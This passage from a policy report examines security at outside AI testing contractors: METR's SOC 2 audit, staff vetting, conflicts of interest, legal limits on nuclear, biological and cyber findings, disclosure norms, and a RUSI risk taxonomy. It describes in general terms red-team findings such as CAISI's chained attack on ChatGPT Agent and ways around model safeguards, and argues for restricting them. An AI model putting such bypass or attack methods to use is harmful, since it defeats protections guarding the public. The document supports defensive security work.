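These limits are reasonable for an ordinary software company but look looser for a pre-release test that may last less than a week. A whole engagement could begin and end between two access reviews, though METR says its everyday procedures for granting and removing access handle the vast majority of changes and the reviews are meant to catch the rest. Three days is soon enough for an employee who leaves on good terms, but one dismissed for misconduct could copy many transcripts in that time. A new researcher could also work on a sensitive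 model before the training deadline, though METR's onboarding includes confidentiality training, which may cover some of that gap.

The report lists no separate security team among METR's roughly 30 staff, and engineers monitored the systems. METR reported in August 2026 that it had hired a security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. The auditor therefore examined the controls before METR had much dedicated security staff to run them.

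The report also describes controls related to contract terms that are usually private. METR makes security commitments to clients in written agreements, tests its incident response plan at least once a year and carries cybersecurity insurance. The report does not give the amount of cover or the exclusions, which would determine whether the insurance helped after a serious leak.

### What the audit leaves open

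In a Type I report, an auditor gives an opinion on whether an organisation had designed suitable controls on a particular date, but does not test whether people followed them. METR's auditor explicitly made its opinion conditional, finding the design suitable if the controls operated effectively and if Amazon, which hosts most of METR's systems, met its own responsibilities.

For a Type II report, the auditor tests what happened over a period, usually several months or a year. To check the rule on leavers, for instance, the auditor would compare people's last days with the dates their accounts were closed. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026) is a typical example from an unrelated business, which sells software for designing materials. It covers the year to 28 February 2026, and its final section describes both the controls and the auditor's tests of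 them. The corresponding section of METR's report has no tests. The updates METR had listed by early November 2026 did not include a Type II report.

The scope of an audit matters as much as its type. METR's audit covered the platform on which it runs evaluations, but excluded developer sandboxes, where staff try out new code, and accounts that are not part of the live system. Such exclusions are common and keep the cost of an audit down, but they leave out the places where researchers experiment with fewer checks and might leave an API key. The personal server from which thieves took a key in March 2026 would presumably have been outside the scope as well.

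An organisation also chooses its own controls for meeting the SOC 2 criteria, and the wording can be undemanding. METR's audited control on logins requires "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys" (MFA is a second proof of identity, and an SSH key is a file that takes the place of a password). This is considerably weaker than the hardware-backed login that METR says it requires. METR may well require hardware-backed login, but the auditor's opinion would not show it. Two contractors with the same kind of report could have very different security, so a developer needs to read the controls in each report.

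METR also seems optimistic when it says in the report that it can meet its commitments without any complementary controls by its clients. That may be true of its own servers, but the developer issues the API keys and is the only party that can cancel them.

The audit report also became outdated quickly. METR had already changed its main internal service for running evaluations by the time the auditor signed. METR also stated in the report that no significant incidents had occurred since August 2025, and both of its notable incidents of 2026 occurred within the next five months.

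METR refers to its "SOC 2 Type I certification", a common but slightly misleading term. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, distinguishes the attestation report that SOC 2 provides from the formal certification available under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that an organisation met a common standard, whereas the useful information in a SOC 2 report is in the detail, and many organisations show their reports only to clients. METR has made that detail public, and a Type I report is a sensible first step for an organisation of 30 people.

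### Vetting staff

METR conducts background and reference checks when it hires. Its SOC 2 report lists Checkr, a commercial screening company, as its background check supplier. Such checks typically confirm a person's identity, look for criminal convictions and sometimes verify past jobs. They are much less thorough than the investigation for a government security clearance. METR's published controls do not specify which records are searched or require the check to be repeated after hiring.

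Background checks are best at catching people who have lied about their past or have a record of dishonesty. They are of little use in identifying someone with a clean history who later runs into debt, falls out with a manager or comes under pressure from a foreign government. Reference checks are somewhat more useful for assessing judgement and discretion, though applicants usually choose their own referees.

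METR's employees must also sign a confidentiality agreement and a code of conduct when they join, and breaking the code can lead to disciplinary action. These documents make the rules clear and give METR something to enforce, but they will not deter someone who expects not to be caught.

So it matters more how much damage one person can do after passing the checks. The information barriers help by keeping most of METR's staff from accessing a given pre-release model. METR also requires someone other than the author to approve each change to its live code, which makes it harder for one engineer to weaken the proxy's permission checks unnoticed. It encrypts certain sensitive documents so that only authorised devices can decrypt them.

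Insider risk is particularly hard for small organisations to control. With a staff of 30, presumably only a handful of people administer the login system, the proxy and the database of transcripts, and they can bypass the restrictions that apply to everyone else. METR limits administrative access to authorised personnel and protects its dedicated administrator accounts with extra security from Google. This protection makes the accounts harder to steal but does not stop administrators from misusing them. A larger company can require two administrators to approve a sensitive action and have a separate team review the logs, whereas at a small contractor the person who reviews the logs may well also run the system.

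Even strict barriers cannot stop an authorised researcher from photographing a screen. Careful selection and monitoring are the main protection against leaks by the few people who work directly on a model.

### Conflicts of interest

Conflict-of-interest rules exist mostly to prevent biased test results, but they also matter for security. A researcher who owns shares in a developer has a reason to trade on an unpublished result or pass it to someone who can.

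Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) has the clearest rule for individuals. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it. Read literally, the rule does not cover a researcher who owns shares in a competitor, although that person might gain just as much from seeing the results early. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so news about one can easily affect the value of another.

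Apollo Research charges the organisations it works for, but it will not make its fee depend on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations that it tests or expects to test. The ban on investments became more relevant in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can take investors' money while pursuing a stated social purpose.

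METR says it relies on donations and cannot accept any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It still depends on developers for free model access, which a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw.

SecureBio accepts funding to cover its costs in some engagements with companies and declines it in others. It discloses in each public report which arrangement applied. SecureBio says that no developer may have organisational or financial control over its research.

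Irregular is more commercial. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that it earned millions of dollars a year. It named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies it works with. This funding is not improper, and it could pay for better security than a nonprofit can afford. But venture capital firms often invest in several AI companies, so a contractor with such backers needs a strict rule that keeps developers' secrets and unpublished results from its investors.

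### Temporary experts and subcontractors

Testing contractors often hire specialists for short periods, and their vetting rules are less clear for these specialists than for employees. In METR's audited controls, the background check applies to "new employees". For contractors, the report lists a confidentiality agreement when they are engaged but no background check. METR may check some of them anyway, but the controls would permit a temporary expert to start work after signing only the agreement. After the incidents of 2026, METR clarified and expanded its security policies for both employees and contractors, particularly on keeping credentials and data off personal devices.

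Full screening of every temporary expert would be excessive. A virologist who spends a weekend reviewing exam questions needs much less scrutiny than one who spends a month prompting a model with reduced safeguards. SecureBio, for example, recruits outside experts to write and review hard questions about practical problems in biology laboratories. They can do this without using a pre-release model or seeing its answers. But they do see questions, and perhaps answers, about knowledge that SecureBio chose because it is hard to find on the web or in the scientific literature. Someone who wrote a few questions would learn little, but an editor with the full set would have more sensitive information.

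Subcontracting raises the same problem at the level of whole organisations. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads a consortium that won a contract from the European Commission's AI Office to monitor how AI might make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. The other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and SecureBio (SecureBio, 2026). Each of the six organisations has its own staff, computers and hiring practices. The work is due to last three years, long enough for many people to join and leave.

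If all six members could read the same sensitive results, an attacker would need to breach only one of them to get those results. The lead organisation can avoid this by giving each member only the information its work requires. For example, SecureBio's work includes supplying biological tests it has already built, and a partner that analyses policy has no obvious need to see the test questions or a model's answers.

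METR's SOC 2 report lists suppliers including Amazon for hosting, Google for email and documents, Slack for internal messages and OpenAI as an "AI tool". METR says it carries out due diligence on new suppliers, signs non-disclosure agreements before sharing information, and reviews critical suppliers at least once a year. It has also worked with Amazon, Google and OpenAI as AI developers, so it may store confidential information about one developer on another's servers. METR encrypts certain sensitive materials so that only authorised devices can open them, which protects those documents well. For other materials, it has to rely on the supplier's contract and internal controls.

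Security consultants are hard to restrict because their work requires broad access. METR hired the firm Calif to check its findings after the March theft and later to test its systems by attacking them. A testing contractor needs to vet such a firm at least as carefully as its own researchers, since the consultants will learn where its defences are weak.

### What other contractors publish

METR's level of detail is unusual.

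| Contractor | Access controls | Vetting and confidentiality | Outside assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Described from login to transcript permissions | Background and reference checks; confidentiality agreements and training | SOC 2 Type I, for August 2025 |
| Apollo Research | Listed in general terms | Least privilege; non-disclosure agreements; removal for financial interests | Working towards ISO certification and SOC 2 Type II in late 2025 |
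| SecureBio | None in its published principles | Conflict-of-interest rules, but nothing on screening staff | None in its published principles |
| Irregular | None found | None found | None found |
| FAR.AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trajectory Labs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Soon after its founding, Apollo Research (2023) planned to hide the identity of models from its own staff, so that a researcher running a test would see "model 1" instead of the developer's name. This goes further than METR's codenames, because the people who run METR's tests know which company they are dealing with. Hiding the developer's identity may also make the results fairer, but it is probably hard to sustain in a long investigation, where researchers have to discuss odd behaviour with the developer and may recognise the model from its style.

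Apollo sorted projects into public, private and secret. Every new project started as secret, and anyone who wanted to share it more widely had to justify the change. The director normally made the decision with the person who had proposed the project. The 2025 norms keep the same default. Starting from the strictest level is safer than METR's approach of assigning a level by content, because a project that nobody has classified stays restricted. But it can slow useful publication.

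Apollo says much less about its technical security measures. In 2023 it declined to discuss its information security practices publicly, "for obvious reasons". Two years later it listed strong authentication, role-based access, protection for staff devices, physical security, email protection and logging, but did not explain how any of them worked. It invited organisations with concerns to ask for details of its security programme.

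Apollo Research's 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Security Engineer*, also describes the post as the company's first dedicated security hire, reporting to the chief executive. The engineer would manage staff accounts, build secure procedures for people joining and leaving, and lead certification work. Apollo had already been testing developers' models for some time, so other staff must have handled security alongside their main jobs. In September 2026, Apollo argued that outside evaluators need the same access as a developer's employees. If developers agree, they would have good reason to ask for more detail on how Apollo screens the people it sends.

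SecureBio's published principles concern the independence and quality of its tests. SecureBio keeps one set of questions that it shares with nobody outside the organization, to detect whether a model has trained on the others, and it searches the public internet for leaked questions. It also reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. The principles do not cover logins, storage or staff screening, although SecureBio asks developers for models with reduced safeguards.

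Irregular appears not to have publicly described its own security controls or staff vetting. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes a platform for running controlled simulations on frontier models but does not explain how Irregular protects developers' material. It is unclear whether FAR.AI and Trajectory Labs, another testing contractor, publish policies on these subjects.

A contractor's silence about its controls is weak evidence that they are poor. Irregular is a security company and may well have stronger controls than METR. Publishing details could also help attackers. METR's SOC 2 report names many of the products that protect its systems, and an attacker could use that list to plan. The risk is probably small, since good controls should still work when people know about them. Publishing details also lets outsiders find gaps that a general assurance would hide, such as METR's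 missing background check for contractors.

At least some developers hold contractors to a standard that they have not published. Apollo's advertisement says the new engineer would write technical documentation for partner developers and show that Apollo meets the standard they require for continued work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members are in the best position to know, but they also benefit from strict requirements, which give them a reason to turn testers away. Without published requirements, a contractor that a developer rejects on security grounds cannot show that the decision was unfair.

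## Storing and sharing weapons-relevant findings

A leaked transcript can do harm even if no outsider ever reaches the model, and the model's answers are only part of the hazardous material a test produces. A good set of questions shows which problems specialists consider the real obstacles to making a weapon, and the marking scheme contains the right answers even if the model got every question wrong. Prompts that defeated the safeguards during a test may also work on the public version. Even a bare result can do harm. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* of "attention hazards", where a report makes people aware of a kind of misuse they might not have considered.

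The rules a contractor has to follow depend heavily on the field.

| Finding | Main limits on a private US contractor | When the hazard fades |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Atomic Energy Act, which can cover privately produced information | Rarely |
| Biological or chemical | Export controls, criminal law on helping attackers, the testing agreement, voluntary norms | Rarely |
| Flaw in software | Anti-hacking law, the testing agreement, the custom of coordinated disclosure | After users install the repair |
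| Way around a model's safeguards | The testing agreement, voluntary norms | After the developer fixes it, unless the method also works on other models |

### Nuclear findings and the "born secret" rule

In most fields, US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, a category that covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and on the production of their key materials, except what officials have declassified. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or how, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

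Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model's output could be Restricted Data even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. Their main precedent is the government's 1979 suit to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used public material and interviews, but the government argued that the danger lay in combining the ideas. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

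The Energy Department's rules are less sweeping than the phrase "born secret" suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) applies to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, which would include a testing contractor. Officials presume that new information meeting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until they rule on it. But if someone produced the information privately, without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and only in writing. It is therefore unclear whether a contractor's transcript is legally classified before anyone in government has seen it.

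A careful contractor would treat such a transcript as classified anyway. Zhang and Henderson explain that the act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. A researcher who came across an answer and stored it securely would probably be safe, but one who published it would struggle to claim ignorance, because they had set out to test whether the model could help with a nuclear weapon.

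Most answers about nuclear science raise no such problem. Officials generally presume that basic physics and most information on civilian reactors are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. They cannot classify new information if they have significant doubt about the need. But the detailed guides that settle borderline cases go only to people with a need to know, so testers without clearances may be unable to tell whether an answer is classified.

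A tester also cannot find out whether a model's answer is accurate by asking a friend at a weapons laboratory. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether suspected secrets in the open literature are accurate, because a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. The same reasoning applies to a model's answer.

The storage rules are even more awkward for a small firm. Anyone holding material that may contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level it might need until an authorised person reviews it, and must get the Energy Department's approval before releasing it publicly. When an agency refers a question that existing guidance doesn't cover, officials have up to 90 days to decide, and everyone must treat the material as at least Secret in the meantime. An uncleared contractor has no approved place to keep Secret material, so its best course is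 probably to stop the test, isolate the record without copying it, and call the Energy Department.

A collection can also be more sensitive than its parts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the selection or completeness of the facts adds enough value. If a contractor has asked 20 models the same nuclear questions, the full set of transcripts might therefore need more protection than any one of them.

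Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and set up a clear process for companies that approach it. They point out that informal conversations with officials may work for a few large developers but not for smaller ones. A small testing contractor has the same difficulty.

### Tests by cleared government staff

Developers can avoid most of these problems by letting the government run the nuclear tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In such a setting, cleared specialists can ask classified questions and judge the answers against what they know.

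The drawback is that the developer may not be allowed to see what went wrong. After a year of tests, the NNSA dealt with this by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs, which NNSA staff had written at a classification level they could share. The signs separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

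Anthropic, for its part, could not share its users' conversations with the NNSA to check the classifier. It generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Almost no prompts are harmful in real use, so the test was a poor guide to how often the classifier would flag innocent users. Once deployed, it wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news, which Anthropic's later review steps identified as harmless.

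This arrangement used classified findings to build a working safeguard without releasing them. But the public has to take the findings on trust, because neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has said in any detail what Claude could do.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models in several fields. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes give it models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers several versions, including some with no protections.

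In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum says outside testers can be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data and expertise. In practice, a private firm can do that work only if it has staff with security clearances.

### Getting a clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that a person may see classified information. In the United States, the person's firm also needs approval, usually called a facility clearance, and cannot apply for it directly. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor the firm. The firm must also need the access to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government. A contract to test a model for OpenAI would not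 obviously count, because the need is OpenAI's rather than a government's.

The firm must be organised under US law and located in the United States, and it must not be under too much foreign ownership or influence. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need clearances. The firm needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises. A nonprofit with 30 staff could meet these conditions, but it would have to set up a good deal of security bureaucracy for what might be a few weeks of work a year.

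Clearances also take far longer than most tests. ClearanceJobs reported in 2026 that industry applicants to the Defense Department waited an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret clearance. The government's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* gives much lower figures of 57 and 44 days, but these cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest 10% of cases. The decision that follows now takes longer than the investigation. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

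Firms have even less information about how long a facility clearance will take. The trade guide *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which processes most facility clearances, publishes no processing time and returns 67% of application packages as incomplete. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90% of firms within 14 days of receiving a package. Even if it meets that target, a firm's key staff still need their own clearances. Nuclear weapons information normally requires an Energy Department clearance, and the Defense Department's waiting times are only a rough guide to how long that takes.

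Foreign experts face a more basic obstacle because only US citizens qualify for a clearance, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. Non-citizens can get a limited access authorisation, but only up to the Secret level and for one project, and DCSA cancels it when the project ends. According to ClearanceJobs (2018), these authorisations are meant for people with unique or unusual skills. A leading foreign virologist might qualify, but a foreign nuclear physicist would gain little, because the authorisation does not cover Restricted Data. A firm based and incorporated in Britain would need clearance from the British government, which US officials would then verify through official channels.

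Contractor staff with a clearance also cannot publish classified results, and they may need government permission to publish related work. This is a serious drawback for an organisation such as METR, whose public reports are much of the reason for involving it. For most small contractors, it makes sense to test general scientific ability with unclassified questions and leave the classified ones to the NNSA.

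### Biological and chemical findings

A private contractor's biological or chemical findings are not normally classified, however dangerous they are. The US government can classify the results of work that contractors do for it, but it has no rule for pathogens or nerve agents equivalent to the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons information. A laboratory method may help both a vaccine maker and an attacker, so a rule covering everything dangerous would also cover a great deal of medicine.

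Besides export controls, some general criminal laws apply. US law prohibits teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner does. In Britain, possessing a record likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the holder has a reasonable excuse, which authorised safety testing would presumably provide. Neither of these criminal laws sets rules for how contractors store transcripts.

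Rules on dual-use research, meaning research with both peaceful and harmful uses, are unlikely to fill this gap. The US policy of May 2024 mainly covers laboratory work on dangerous agents at institutions with federal funding. For purely computational work, it only encourages institutions to do a similar review. In May 2025 a presidential order required officials to revise or replace the policy, so contractors need to check the current text. Asking a model questions would generally fall outside rules of this kind, but if the contractor paid a laboratory to test whether the model's instructions worked, the experiment could fall within them.

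The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, published in March 2025, are the most detailed attempt to fill the gap. They sort information by who should see it and reflect discussions among the Forum's members.

| Tier | Who may see the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, models tested, high-level methods and findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted experts, other developers, relevant agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques used to get the most out of the model |
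| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

The tiers are defaults, and a bad enough result can move an item to a higher tier. For example, evaluators would usually name the model they tested, but not if this would point attackers to a model with an unrepaired weakness. This is sensible, but if a contractor names the model in every report except one, readers will guess that the unnamed model has such a weakness.

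The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing information about a model's weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit makes sense for a trick that works on one version of one model, since that version may be out of use within a year, but not for a method of producing a pathogen, which will work just as well years later.

The tiers also do not list the full text of a harmful answer, which is what most needs protection. They include example tasks and detailed results, and a contractor could reasonably put the full text in the strictest tier, but they set no rules for encryption, backups or deletion. The Forum's separate report on third-party assessments calls for strict data handling and robust access controls, and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, but it does not set a technical standard either.

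SecureBio likewise does not say what protection it would consider adequate for its tests. The omission matters more than it did two years ago, when such tests mostly showed that models made too many mistakes to be much help. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, which suggests that some transcripts now contain useful instructions.

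Testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows that testers can share detailed findings with a developer privately, and that little of that detail needs to be published. From May 2025 the institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, using helpful-only models and unreleased safeguards. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met roughly once a week while OpenAI fixed the problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the kinds of weakness the institute found and what OpenAI changed, but gives no prompts. It also reports the institute's view that, by the end, finding a general way past the protections took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Readers can learn from this account that the protections improved, but they can't check by how much.

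### Flaws in software

Cyber findings have the most established procedures, because security researchers have been finding dangerous flaws in other people's products for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the product's maker, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. The deadline matters because a maker under no pressure may leave the flaw in place, and an attacker may find it too.

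CAISI followed this pattern in 2025 when it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers found two flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. They later combined the flaws with another weakness to produce an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day and described it publicly that September. The testers' initial mistake is a good reason to protect information about even apparently harmless flaws until they are fixed.

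The routine becomes more complicated when an AI model finds the flaws, because a model can find them much faster than a human team can. Irregular followed the routine for the flaws that GPT-6 Astra discovered. But a small open-source project, perhaps with two volunteers, could receive dozens of reports in a week and struggle to tell the serious ones from the false ones. Contractors can reduce the burden by confirming each flaw before reporting it, though they then hold unreported flaws for longer.

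The testing agreement may also make it harder to report a flaw to the product's maker. The maker will want to know how the contractor found the flaw, and an honest answer could reveal that an unreleased model exists and is good at hacking. The contractor can report the flaw without naming the model, but it would be wise to agree on this with the developer before testing starts.

Contractors normally send their results to the developer first, which creates another problem when a finding concerns another company's product. If an OpenAI model finds a flaw in a Google product, a full transcript would give OpenAI an unpatched vulnerability in a competitor's software. Giving OpenAI only a score and a general description until Google has released a patch would be safer, but this works only if the contractor keeps the transcripts on its own systems and OpenAI does not log the model's output.

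US government agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work, so a contractor that wants the flaw repaired should contact the maker directly.

Ways around a model's safeguards are harder to repair, and one that works on a model from OpenAI may also work on one from Anthropic. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about such weaknesses, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* limits recipients to using the information for safety and security purposes. The pilot sharing arrangement covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not testing contractors, and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments.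 A contractor that finds a weakness likely to affect every model must usually rely on its client to warn the other developers, since its confidentiality agreement may prevent it from warning them itself.

### Whether to publish

The main argument for publishing is that outsiders cannot check a secret test. If a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, outsiders need to know how difficult the questions were, how hard the testers tried and how well human experts did. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the safeguards were on or that the testers gave up early. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) compare the risk to Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and to the drug company Merck's concealment of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx.

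Publishing findings can also warn governments and vaccine makers to prepare for a coming capability, and other developers to look for it in their own models. This warning is especially useful before a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back.

The case for withholding is that publication is irreversible. A contractor that withholds too much can publish more later, but it can't recall a working method it has already revealed. Most readers of a technical report don't need the method anyway. They need to know whether the test was any good, and answering that is often less dangerous.

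STREAM, the standard McCaslin and colleagues propose, is based on that difference. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The criteria cover, for example, the number of questions, how the graders worked, which safeguards were active and what score would have caused concern. The team, which included staff from METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 outside experts and dropped or changed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive.

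Each report should include at least one example question with a sample answer, but the developer may black out the dangerous parts. In the example McCaslin and colleagues provide, the redactions hide the pathogen, the modification and every step of the procedure. The reader still learns roughly how long the missing passages are and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test, which conveys how demanding the test is without revealing the answer.

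If a developer cannot safely publish something that the standard requires, it can give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. This is probably the best available compromise, but the independent body needs specialists who can judge the material, and it becomes one more place from which someone could steal it. The added risk of theft may be small, because several developers already share many such details with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

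STREAM and the Forum's tiers conflict in places. For example, STREAM asks developers to describe in reasonable detail how they got the best performance out of the model, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. The Forum would share these techniques only with trusted experts, since they could also help someone misuse the model. It acknowledges that many experts favour publishing them and says its members could not reach a consensus. As one compromise, it suggests publishing how many hours the testers spent and their general approach. Readers could then tell if the testers had put in too little effort, but not if the test was badly designed.

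Some experts told the Forum that developers should be more open when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, and such claims are fairly safe to document. But when a model passes a dangerous threshold, its developer has good reason to publish little more than the risk level. As a result, the public will tend to know most about the least dangerous models. An independent reader with full access is therefore most valuable when the public report is least detailed.

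Neither scheme guarantees a good test. STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a report can earn full marks while describing a badly flawed evaluation, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge.

### One hazardous answer, from grading to deletion

Suppose a small American nonprofit is testing the biology skills of a pre-release model with reduced safeguards. One of its answers appears to solve a practical problem that stops most people from making a known biological agent. No law or published standard prescribes what the nonprofit should do next, but the practices described above suggest a reasonable procedure.

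Automated grading can expose a hazardous answer before anyone has read it. Contractors often use a second AI model to grade responses, and if that model belongs to another company, the grading software sends the answer to that company's servers. A contractor can prevent this by grading sensitive tests with a model on its own computers or one that the client developer provides.

As few people as possible should read the model's answer. The researcher who ran the test has probably seen it, and one or two vetted biologists need to judge whether it is correct and hard to find elsewhere. They can read it on the contractor's equipment without receiving a copy. A panel of ten would give a more reliable judgement, but the improvement rarely justifies exposing the answer to more people. Colleagues on other projects need to know only that the contractor has restricted an item.

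If the biologists agree that the answer is hazardous, the contractor should move it from the ordinary transcript database to an encrypted store that only named people can open. A placeholder with the question's number and score can stay behind to keep the statistics complete. The contractor also has to search chat messages, grading logs and backups for stray copies. METR found misplaced data in May 2026, which shows that this search is worthwhile.

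The contractor should tell the developer about a serious finding the same day, through a contact agreed in advance. In the first message, the contractor needs to say only that there is a serious finding and in what general area. The two sides can then arrange a secure way to share the text, and the developer can decide whether to delay the release or add protection. If the finding is serious enough, the contractor should also tell CAISI or its British counterpart. The testing agreement has to allow this, and that permission is much easier to negotiate before anyone has found anything.

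The public report can give the model's name, the broad field, the type of test, the overall score and the risk level. It should include a redacted example, preferably a different question of similar difficulty, and a statement from an independent institute that has read the original. If the developer has not yet fixed a weakness the answer exposed, the contractor should delay that part of the report.

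Deletion is the least settled step, because developers and contractors have not published a common retention period. The contractor has good reason to keep the full answer until the developer has made its release decision and the independent institute has checked the finding. After that, one copy with the developer or the institute should be enough to settle later disputes or meet a regulator's request. The contractor can delete its copies and keep the score, the experts' judgement and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who later questions the finding can use the hash to check whether the surviving copy is the original, but nobody can reconstruct a long answer from the hash.

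Backups may preserve the text for weeks after the contractor deletes it, so the agreement should count the retention period from the date the last backup expires. The contractor will also want to reuse the question on the next model, so it has to protect the question and its marking scheme for as long as the test remains in use. Both may contain much the same information as the deleted answer.

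## Expert assessments of the security risks of outside access

Hurel and colleagues' May 2026 study for RUSI is the most detailed public attempt to rank the security risks of letting outsiders test AI models. It appeared before the year's main incidents at testing contractors became public, so its ratings depend heavily on expert judgement.

The team held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted experts individually. The 39 people involved included AI engineers, testers, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI developers, and some reviewed drafts in early 2026. The study covers only the testing of closed models by private organisations and independent researchers, and excludes government testers.

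Google funded the project and has a stake in its conclusions, because it decides how much access outsiders get to its own models. The conclusions do not obviously favour Google, since Hurel and colleagues urge developers not to let security concerns get in the way of important tests. The funding and the developers' presence may have had more effect on what counted as a risk, because several of the categories mainly describe losses to a developer.

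### The seven risk categories

| Category | What happens | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone takes the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied its models this way |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model | A former Google employee charged with stealing AI trade secrets |
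| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by removing its safeguards | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model | A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that exposed private data |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | The leak of Meta's LLaMA |
| Credential compromise | Someone uses a stolen login or key | The theft of access tokens from a sales chatbot |
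| Access persistence | Access outlasts the authorised period and someone exploits it | A folder that a firm working for Anthropic left open |

Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible result of the other seven.

They acknowledge that the examples need not come from outside testing. Only the LLaMA leak involved researchers who had received a model to study. WormGPT's maker started from an open model, a type the study excludes, and could alter it without permission. The open folder was a configuration mistake, and there is no evidence that anyone misused it. The examples show that most of these kinds of failure do occur in the technology industry, but not how often they occur at testing contractors.

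### The access–risk matrix

The study's central matrix rates eight kinds of access against the seven categories and weaponisation. A "high" rating means the access is a primary route to the harm and an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker meaningfully, and "low" means it helps only indirectly or to a limited extent.

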